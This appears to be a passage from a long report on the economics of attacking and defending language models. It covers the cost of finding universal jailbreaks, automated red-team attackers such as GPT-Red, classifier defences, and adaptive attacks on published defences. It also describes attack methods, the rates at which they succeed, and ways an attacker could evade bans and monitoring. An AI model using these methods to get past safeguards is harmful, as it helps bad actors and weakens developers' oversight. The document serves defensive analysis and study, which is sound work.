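Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, *k* is the number of attempts in the screen (8), *K* is the total number of attempts for a candidate that passes the screen (103), and *s* is the share of candidates that pass it. *V* is the number of candidates in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly *V* / *W* candidates to find one that works.

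The factor *d* corrects for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. For each pair of candidates, the team calculated an overlap *r*, which is the number of techniques the two share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that all candidates have. Each candidate also has a weight *w*, its chance of passing both tests. Then

*d* = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs, including each candidate paired with itself. For ten equally good jailbreaks, *d* is 1 if they have nothing in common and 10 if they all use the same techniques.

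Suppose, to take an invented example, that each attempt costs $0.02 and 5% of candidates pass the screen. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75 attempts. If the attacker has to try 50 candidates and the duplicate factor is 2, the cost is

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50

Without the screen, every candidate takes 103 attempts, and the cost is

$0.02 × 103 × 50 × 2 = $206

Most of the saving from screening comes from the first few attempts. For Grok 4.5, the median estimate across the five fields was $925 with no screen, $122 with a screen of 3 attempts, $164 with 8 and $323 with 30. Beyond a certain point, extra attempts at screening bad candidates cost the attacker more than they save.

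The total of 103 is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. Halving the gap between the two rates would roughly quadruple the sample. An attacker who only wants a few answers could skip most of this testing and pay less than the cost in the table.

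The correction for near-duplicates is also debatable. For someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool, ten variations on one idea are as easy to find as ten unrelated jailbreaks. Without the correction, the cost in the invented example would be $12.75. The correction makes more sense for attackers with their own collections of techniques, who may not have the one idea that works.

These settings greatly affected the dollar figures but never changed the order of the models, so the estimates are more reliable as a ranking than as prices.

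### What the prices leave out

The formula counts only model fees. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they say that for anyone else the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price. The fees exclude the considerable time skilled people would need to adapt dozens of techniques, write the goals and build a reliable judge. For a single jailbreak, this work could easily cost more than everything in the table, but an attacker only has to do it once.

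The formula also leaves out the consequences of getting caught. A company that sees thousands of requests about nerve agents from one customer can close the account. The attacker then needs new accounts and payment details, and may have to work more slowly to avoid attention. Menon and Cheng's concern about repeated calls applies strongly here, because 50 candidates at 12.75 attempts each add up to about 640 suspicious requests.

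The estimates could also be too high because the team excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as PAIR and TAP, which would have cost too much to run on so many goals. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The lack of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't show what an attacker using an adaptive method would have to pay.

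The judge also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks when FAR.AI compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, while wrongly passing only 2.3% of the failures. If it missed successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of goals would score only about 58%, and a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach the 75% bar. Some real universal jailbreaks probably failed the test for this reason, which would make the estimated cost of finding one too high.

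The problem may be worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes in a sample of 60. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail. The misses can't be that common for every attack, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the judge's errors may be one reason the random search found no biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 200 sampled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses successes against the strongest models.

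FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. If some were wrong in ways that mattered, the cost per useful answer would be higher.

### Measuring computation instead of money

Companies change their prices, and those prices are hard to compare with the cost of running an open-weight model on one's own hardware. Some researchers therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters uses roughly 2 × *N* × *L* operations to process *L* tokens. Computing gradients adds about twice that number.

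Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, used this scale to compare four kinds of attack: mathematical optimisation, prompts that a model refines, repeated sampling with selection of the best result, and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine prompts. They described the relation between computation and success with a saturating exponential curve, which in its simplest form is

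success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−computation / scale))

On such a curve, success rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If a certain amount of computation takes an attack halfway to the ceiling, doubling that amount takes it three quarters of the way, and tripling it takes it seven eighths. More computation can't take the attack past the ceiling, so an attacker who has reached that point needs a different method to improve further.

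Attacks based on prompting tended to achieve the most for a given amount of computation. Wang and colleagues also found that misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other harmful content, so the computation an attack needs depends on its goal as well as its method.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attack needs for half of its attempts at a goal to succeed. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a system's "work factor" is the computation needed to break it. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made templates on three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. The figures are in trillions of operations per goal.

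| Target's parameters | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Against the largest model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. This is partly because GCG runs the target more than a hundred times to choose each change to its string. None of these attacks took long. On one graphics processor, PAIR or the templates took between half an hour and an hour to run up to ten steps on each of 200 goals, or 9 to 18 seconds per goal. GCG took between 3 and 10 hours, or about 1 to 3 minutes per goal.

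GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, mostly because each step takes more compute on a larger model. The largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues present the increase as strong protection, and GCG's success rate after ten steps did fall from 99% to 73%, but the templates still worked 94% of the time against the largest model.

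The computation needed also varied by goal within a single model. In a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, attacks using templates needed about five times as much computation to obtain harassment as to obtain help with cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some kinds of harm much better than others. An average over all goals would not show this difference, just as AMT-X's average does not show the cost of its hardest goal.

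Counting operations doesn't work for attacks someone else has already developed. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would register as requiring no operations, because the search took place before the measurement began. Prices in dollars have the same problem. The first person to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 might pay $164, but anyone who receives a copy pays only for using it.

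### How this compares with human effort

Programmes that pay people to find jailbreaks give a rough idea of what the work costs without full automation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tests at Anthropic in which people attacked Claude models protected by separate classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

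People found four universal jailbreaks against an older version of the classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own estimate. They found one against a newer version after 100 hours, and none against the final version in more than 1,700 hours. The 13 serious weaknesses found in the older version, including the four universal jailbreaks, took 695,000 queries in total, or about 53,000 per weakness.

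Even at $20 an hour, 27 hours of work would be worth $540, close to the $581 that FAR.AI estimated for finding a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the screen. The targets and standards of success differ, so the comparison shows only that an automated search of a weakly defended model can cost less than a few days of a skilled person's time.

The prizes for jailbreaks are much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

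A prize has to attract people who will probably win nothing, so it doesn't measure the cost of an attack. A tester who expected to spend 100 hours and had a one in four chance of winning $50,000 would earn an average of $125 an hour. OpenAI also sets the amount according to what the information is worth to it. Still, the prizes are a reminder that the few hundred dollars in FAR.AI's table apply to only two models and four fields. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field.

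People can also attack a model with the help of software, and the cost then includes both their labour and any model fees. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got a model protected by an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

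## What do defenders gain from attackers of their own?

A search like FAR.AI's produces a list of attacks that work. A developer can do more with that list than an outsider can, because the developer can change the model. In the discount-code example, the engineer kept the successful conversation to retrain the shop's bot. Large developers now repeat this process many times before a release, and an attacker model supplies many of the attacks.

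### The defensive cycle

The process has five steps:

1. Generate attacks. An attacker model can write far more of them than human testers can.
2. Confirm them. A judge model, a program or a person checks that each reported success is real.
3. Train on them. The developer adds the confirmed attacks to the training data, paired with the response the model should have given. Researchers call this adversarial training. The developer can also train a separate filter to recognise such attacks.
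4. Test for needless refusals, by checking that the model still answers harmless requests.
5. Attack again. The old attacks should now fail, so only new ones can show whether the model has learned anything more general.

A judge's mistakes can do lasting damage in this cycle. If the judge wrongly counts a harmless answer as a successful attack, the developer trains the model to refuse a harmless request. If the judge misses an attack that worked, the weakness stays in the model. Prompt injections are often easier to confirm than jailbreaks, because software can check whether an agent sent a file or changed a price.

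### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack other models while they learned to resist it. *GPT-Red* describes this as self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, such as getting an agent to follow an injected instruction. The defenders, a varied group of language models, earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so a defender that stopped work whenever it saw something suspicious would lose its reward.

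Self-play also pushes the attacker to vary its methods. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 faced a target that never changed, so it could keep asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. GPT-Red's defenders learn to resist attacks that keep working, so the attacker has to find new ones.

Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a success. OpenAI used as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a pretrained model into a finished product. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had done the same for each new model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI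 has kept GPT-Red inside the company.

#### Tests against people and working systems

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios copied from a public competition run by Gray Swan. In that competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026). In OpenAI's version, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, so GPT-Red's lead may come partly from trying more often.

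GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch what the agent did. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Most outside attackers would not have such a good simulation to practise on. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested.

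In a third test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak sensitive data in ten new scenarios. It succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which was only prompted to attack. This fits Panfilov and colleagues' point about specialised training, although GPT-5.5's safety training may also have weakened its attacks.

### Did GPT-5.6 become harder to attack?

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly than most researchers do, to include "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered one class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol.

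"Indirect" injections, hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content, succeeded much more often. OpenAI published those figures almost three weeks later, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rate against Sol as 3.77%. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker would need about 18 indirect attempts for an even chance of success, compared with about 1,400 direct ones.

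GPT-Red wrote the attacks for all these tests, though the scenarios were new. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it could have learned the patterns in them without becoming much more resistant to attacks from other sources.

An outside benchmark gives some support to this worry. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes results on 1,130 attacks that people had written for a Gray Swan competition and that had worked on several models. The table compares these results with OpenAI's for indirect injections.

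| Model | GPT-Red's attacks: success per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models ranked in the opposite order on the two tests. Luna, the smallest, did best against GPT-Red and worst against the attacks people had written. Sol was also barely more resistant to the human attacks than the older GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. GPT-5.6's improvement hardly carried over to this set of attacks, but the comparison can't show how much of it was specific to GPT-Red, because the two tests used different scenarios and counted success differently.

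Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its Opus 5 had the best result, at 2.0%. But Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Anthropic also tested its models without their extra safeguards, while the rival models ran on public services that may have had extra safeguards.

#### The next generation

OpenAI continued this training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and results on outside tests improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, about an eighteenfold improvement. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so even this smaller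 improvement may not come entirely from training.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found Sol about as resistant to multi-turn jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, so a large effort against prompt injection had apparently done little to protect against jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI added new training against jailbreaks. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

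Comparisons of this kind can overstate the newer model's advantage if the test prompts were written to break its predecessors, as they were in the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts in that set from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that adapted to its answers and that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This result is stronger evidence of general improvement than any score against GPT-Red.

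#### Anthropic's adaptive tests

Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. For its coding tests, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of attempts and Opus 5 on 0.56%, though at least one attack worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Software that inspects incoming content for injected instructions reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4. Shade had developed its attacks on earlier models, so attacks developed on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

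Models from one company can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In Anthropic's tests of web browsing without extra safeguards, 0.93% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded against either model.

Outside observers see progress in defending against prompt injection. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times by email to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that no one can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

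### Searching for universal jailbreaks

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It measured this in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, so the total is equivalent to running 1,000 A100s for 29 days. The search combined mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning and methods that use more computation on each attempt.

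OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. An attempt succeeded only if the model completed the task, which is a much stricter standard than a judge's opinion of one answer. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced performance. With the original safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it completed none.

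The fall to zero shows that OpenAI fixed the weakness it found, but it tells us less about weaknesses the search missed. AISI, which could see more of the safeguards' workings than a real attacker could, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

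FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, but it used techniques chosen in advance and could not see how the defences reacted. Together, the results suggest that automated searches had made the model hard to break with known methods, but not safe from experts who could see those reactions.

### Filters trained on generated examples

A developer can also use generated examples to train a filter that monitors the conversation. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that language models generate from a "constitution". This is a set of written rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden, here concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

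The January 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, was meant to make the filters both stronger and cheap enough for everyday use. The previous version examined prompts and answers separately, which left gaps. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a filter that reads each answer alongside its prompt while the model is still writing. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they divided the work into two stages:

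1. A small "probe" checks every conversation. It takes numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing and combines them in a weighted sum, so it adds almost no cost.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger filter, made by retraining Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation too. The system then blocks or allows the answer according to a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

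In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger filter. The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so combining them caught more jailbreaks than either did alone.

The next table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

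| System | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate filters in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the single filter that reads the prompt and answer together.

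The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the previous version's rate, a result this good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours is probably better evidence, although the systems protected different models and the bounty's terms changed during testing.

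The final system would refuse 0.05% of requests, or 1 in 2,000, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original classifiers in 2025. Some of those refusals are correct, so the rate of needless ones is lower. But biologists and chemists may be refused far more often than other people, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other filters did.

OpenAI similarly found that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red caused no loss of ability and no increase in needless refusals. The separate filters for cyber requests block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but OpenAI acknowledges that they can also hinder legitimate users. Those users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

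People carried out the attacks in Anthropic's study, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated red teaming to improve the training examples. OpenAI has already done something similar, using universal jailbreaks found by its automated search to improve GPT-5.6's filters.

### Who can afford the cycle

Only a few companies can afford to run the cycle as OpenAI does. Its search for universal jailbreaks would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU hour, not including the cost of training GPT-Red. The cycle also needs specialists to design the scenarios and check the results, and OpenAI repeats much of the work for every new model.

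Some parts of attacking and repairing a model are much cheaper than the full process. AutoRISE found jailbreaks for cents apiece, and Miah and colleagues trained their defence into a small open model. Developers can also buy attacks from a specialist, as Anthropic did with Shade. But a small developer can't easily buy repeated rounds in which a strong attacker adapts to each repaired model.

People who download an open-weight model can leave out its filters and train away its refusals, so the cycle does little to stop a determined user from misusing it. The cycle is more useful against prompt injection, where the person running the model is the likely victim and wants the defences to work. But Claudini's perfect score against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, suggests that defence is much harder when attackers can study the weights.

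A business that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't retrain it against new attacks, but it can attack its own agents, report what it finds and limit what they can do. TechRepublic advises giving agents only the tools they need and requiring a person's approval for payments and data exports. These limits work even when an attack fools the model. In OpenAI's vending-machine test, a fixed rule against selling below cost would have blocked two of GPT-Red's three attacks.

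## Who gains when attacks become cheaper?

Cheap automated attacks help OpenAI find weaknesses before it releases a model, and they help criminals find the weaknesses OpenAI missed. If each attempt costs both sides less, which side gains more also depends on the other work each has to do. Attackers may have to replace banned accounts, and defenders have to repair the model without making it refuse ordinary questions.

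### Why cheap attacks might favour attackers

An attacker needs only one success. If the shop's bot resists 999 of 1,000 attempts to get the staff discount code, the attacker still gets the code. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by the AI security company Irregular, describes the same imbalance in computer break-ins, where attackers can pick the weakest point but defenders have to protect everything.

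Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Someone who wants help with a fraud can use any company's model, so they only need to get past the protections on the least protected model that can do the job. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each and none for Claude Fable 5, which gives an attacker a good reason to use Grok. Attackers have less choice when a task requires one of the most capable models, and they have none in prompt injection, where they have to attack whichever agent the victim uses.

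After a developer fixes one weakness, an attacker can look for a similar one. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had worked to fix the ones AISI reported.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight attacker model once it has been downloaded, whereas a company can cut off a customer's access to a model on its own servers. Open-weight models are improving quickly. According to the security and law site Lawfare, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 came out within about two months of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and performed competitively with them on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. If Panfilov and colleagues are right about the capability gap, each stronger open-weight model makes existing targets easier to jailbreak.

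Irregular adds that many organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers are rare and have more valuable targets. The same is probably true of small companies' chatbots. An expert wouldn't spend 27 hours attacking a shop's discount bot, but someone might well use a program to do it if each attempt costs a few cents.

### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A developer can attack its own model before release, so outsiders start with whatever weaknesses are left. It can test the model in private for as long as it likes, with full access to the weights and filters, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

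After the release, the company sees all the traffic to its model, while an attacker sees only the replies to their own messages. But each company sees only its own customers' traffic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

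A company that runs a model on its own servers can also fix it for every user at once, for example by switching on an improved filter. Ordinary software is harder to protect because each customer has to install the update. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers using known weaknesses that organisations should have patched sooner.

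Large companies can also spread the cost of defence across many users. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks cost an estimated $1 million, which would be one cent per user for a service with 100 million users.

Defenders need more than technical skill to use these advantages. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC's technology chief, David Chismon, cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a stricter filter will block some chemists and security researchers, and someone at the company has to decide how many is too many, while an attacker can try again without anyone's agreement.

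### Adding the price of getting caught

A simple extension of the earlier formula for cost per success adds the cost of losing accounts:

cost per success = (*c* + *d* × *A*) / *p*

Here *c* is the price of an attempt, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *d* is the chance that the company detects it and bans the account, and *A* is the cost of a replacement account. An attempt costs *c* + *dA* on average, and the attacker needs an average of 1/*p* attempts per success.

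Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs $0.07 and succeeds 5% of the time. If nobody is watching, each success costs

$0.07 / 0.05 = $1.40

Now suppose that the company detects one attempt in ten and that a new account costs $20. The cost becomes

($0.07 + 0.1 × $20) / 0.05 = $41.40

Replacing accounts now makes up about 97% of the attacker's costs. The next table changes one number at a time.

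| Change | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| None | $41.40 |
| Each attempt costs half as much | $40.70 |
| Attempts succeed half as often | $82.80 |
| The company detects twice as many attempts | $81.40 |
| A new account costs twice as much | $81.40 |

In this example, halving the price of an attempt saves the attacker only 70 cents per success. A better attacker model would help far more, because it raises *p*. Cheaper attempts matter most where nobody monitors for attacks, since halving *c* then halves the whole cost.

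Different defences change different terms:

- Safety training, including training on generated attacks, lowers *p*.
- Filters also lower *p*, by blocking answers. They raise *d* as well if the company bans customers who trigger them too often.
- Monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns raises *d*.
- Checking customers' identities and payment details raises *A*.
- Higher prices raise *c*, but legitimate customers have to pay them too.

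When defences act on different terms, their effects multiply. Halving *p* and doubling *d* together would raise the cost in the example to $162.80, almost four times the original.

The formula assumes that an attacker still gets the answer when an attempt leads to a ban. If the company blocks the answer whenever it detects an attack, only undetected attempts can succeed. If attempts that would otherwise work are as likely to be detected as those that would fail, then with the same numbers the success rate falls from 5% to 4.5% and the cost rises to $46.

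Averages can also make the attacker's position look worse than it is. In the original example, an attacker loses two accounts per success on average, but has about a 31% chance of succeeding before losing any. Those odds may be good enough for someone who needs only one answer, but someone who needs hundreds will lose many accounts, and each ban leaves the company with a record of the attack, which it can use to lower *p*.

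Whether a price of $41.40 deters attackers depends on what the answer is worth to them. The price would probably put off someone who wants an offensive joke, but not a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars.

### Where the model fails

Replacement accounts can be very cheap. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a seller of hacking tools claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. Putting *A* = $4 into the example lowers the cost per success from $41.40 to $9.40. An attacker who steals an account may pay nothing for it, and its owner pays for the attempts. Banning the account then also harms an innocent customer.

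When an attacker runs an open-weight target on their own computer, its developer can't detect the attack and has no account to ban, so *d* is zero. The attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing, after which *p* no longer depends on finding a jailbreak.

Attackers can also rehearse somewhere else. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks developed on a substitute model can transfer to larger targets, which reduces the computation needed. Suppose an attacker spends $20 practising on an open-weight model and develops an attack that works half the time on the real target. The first success costs

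$20 + ($0.07 + 0.1 × $20) / 0.5 = $24.14

Each later success costs $4.14, as long as the attack keeps working. The company sees about two attempts per success instead of 20, so it has much less to detect.

Rehearsal isn't always so successful, since the attacks in *ContextualJailbreak* transferred to some commercial models far better than to others.

The formula fits prompt injection less well. Someone who hides instructions in an email doesn't need an account with the company that runs the target model. If they are detected, they may lose only an email address, although a failed attack can also alert the victim.

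### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

Anthropic's warning about testing on a fixed set of known attacks also applies to much published research. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks designed or tuned for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

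The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated attack. One was a gradient search like GCG, which they considered unreliable and used on only one defence. Another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. This attacker had no safety training and was given the description of the defence. It made five attempts per session, receiving the target's reply and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each test case.

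The third was an evolutionary search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. In each round, Gemini received a selection of earlier attempts with their results and wrote new attempts. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the software kept a varied set of the best attempts for later rounds. Each search could send up to 800 queries to the target.

#### What the attacks broke

Two of the defences add instructions or markings to the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. A standard fixed attack succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

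Defences based on training did no better. A fixed attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Claudini's agents only had to make Meta-SecAlign print a word, but Nasr's team made it take unwanted actions in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, every time.

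The search got past all four separate filters in 71% to 94% of cases when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures depend on which model the defence protects. With no added defence, the search succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, one of the two prompt-based defences, lowered those rates to 99% and 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini too.

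The researchers deliberately ignored the resources an attack required, to find out whether anyone with enough of them could break each defence. Those resources still matter to a real attacker. Where the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 38 to 110, depending on the defence. If a company detected one query in ten, an attacker would lose about 11 accounts over 110 queries. A defence that eventually fails can therefore still be useful to a company that monitors its traffic, unless the attacker can practise elsewhere.

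Nasr and colleagues also left a promising group of defences, "plan-then-execute" systems, out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. But an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do, so the approach suits a limited range of tasks.

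#### People against the search

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which defences they might be facing. Both the participants and the evolutionary search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison is between one run of the search and many people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the search's result considerably, because its performance varied a lot from run to run.

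The human lead may not have lasted. GPT-Red later beat human testers in OpenAI's own comparison.

### Does more computing power favour attack or defence?

If computing becomes cheaper, attackers can search for longer and defenders can train for longer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured which side gains more from the extra computation, using two families of open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

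Most of the models were classifiers, which sort text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if adding a short string to the text changed a classifier's answer from right to wrong. Software can check the category, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges.

The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the team attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

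The researchers then asked how much computation an attacker needed to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trained for longer. For a model of a given size, the relation was roughly

attack computation = constant × (training computation)^*s*

The exponent *s* was below 1 for every model size compared, so the attacker had the advantage. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides doubled their spending, attacks would succeed more often.

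#### Why larger models might reverse the result

The constant also changed with model size. Howe and colleagues measured the computation used for attacks and for adversarial training as shares of the computation used to pretrain the model. For the same share spent on adversarial training, attacking a larger model tended to take a larger share. Attackers had the advantage at the sizes the study tested, but if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it.

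Without safety training, larger classifiers were only sometimes harder to fool. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another even though it had more than 50 times as many parameters.

The forecast rests on several assumptions that may not hold for chatbots:

- The main attack, GCG, needs the target's weights, which most attackers of commercial chatbots don't have.
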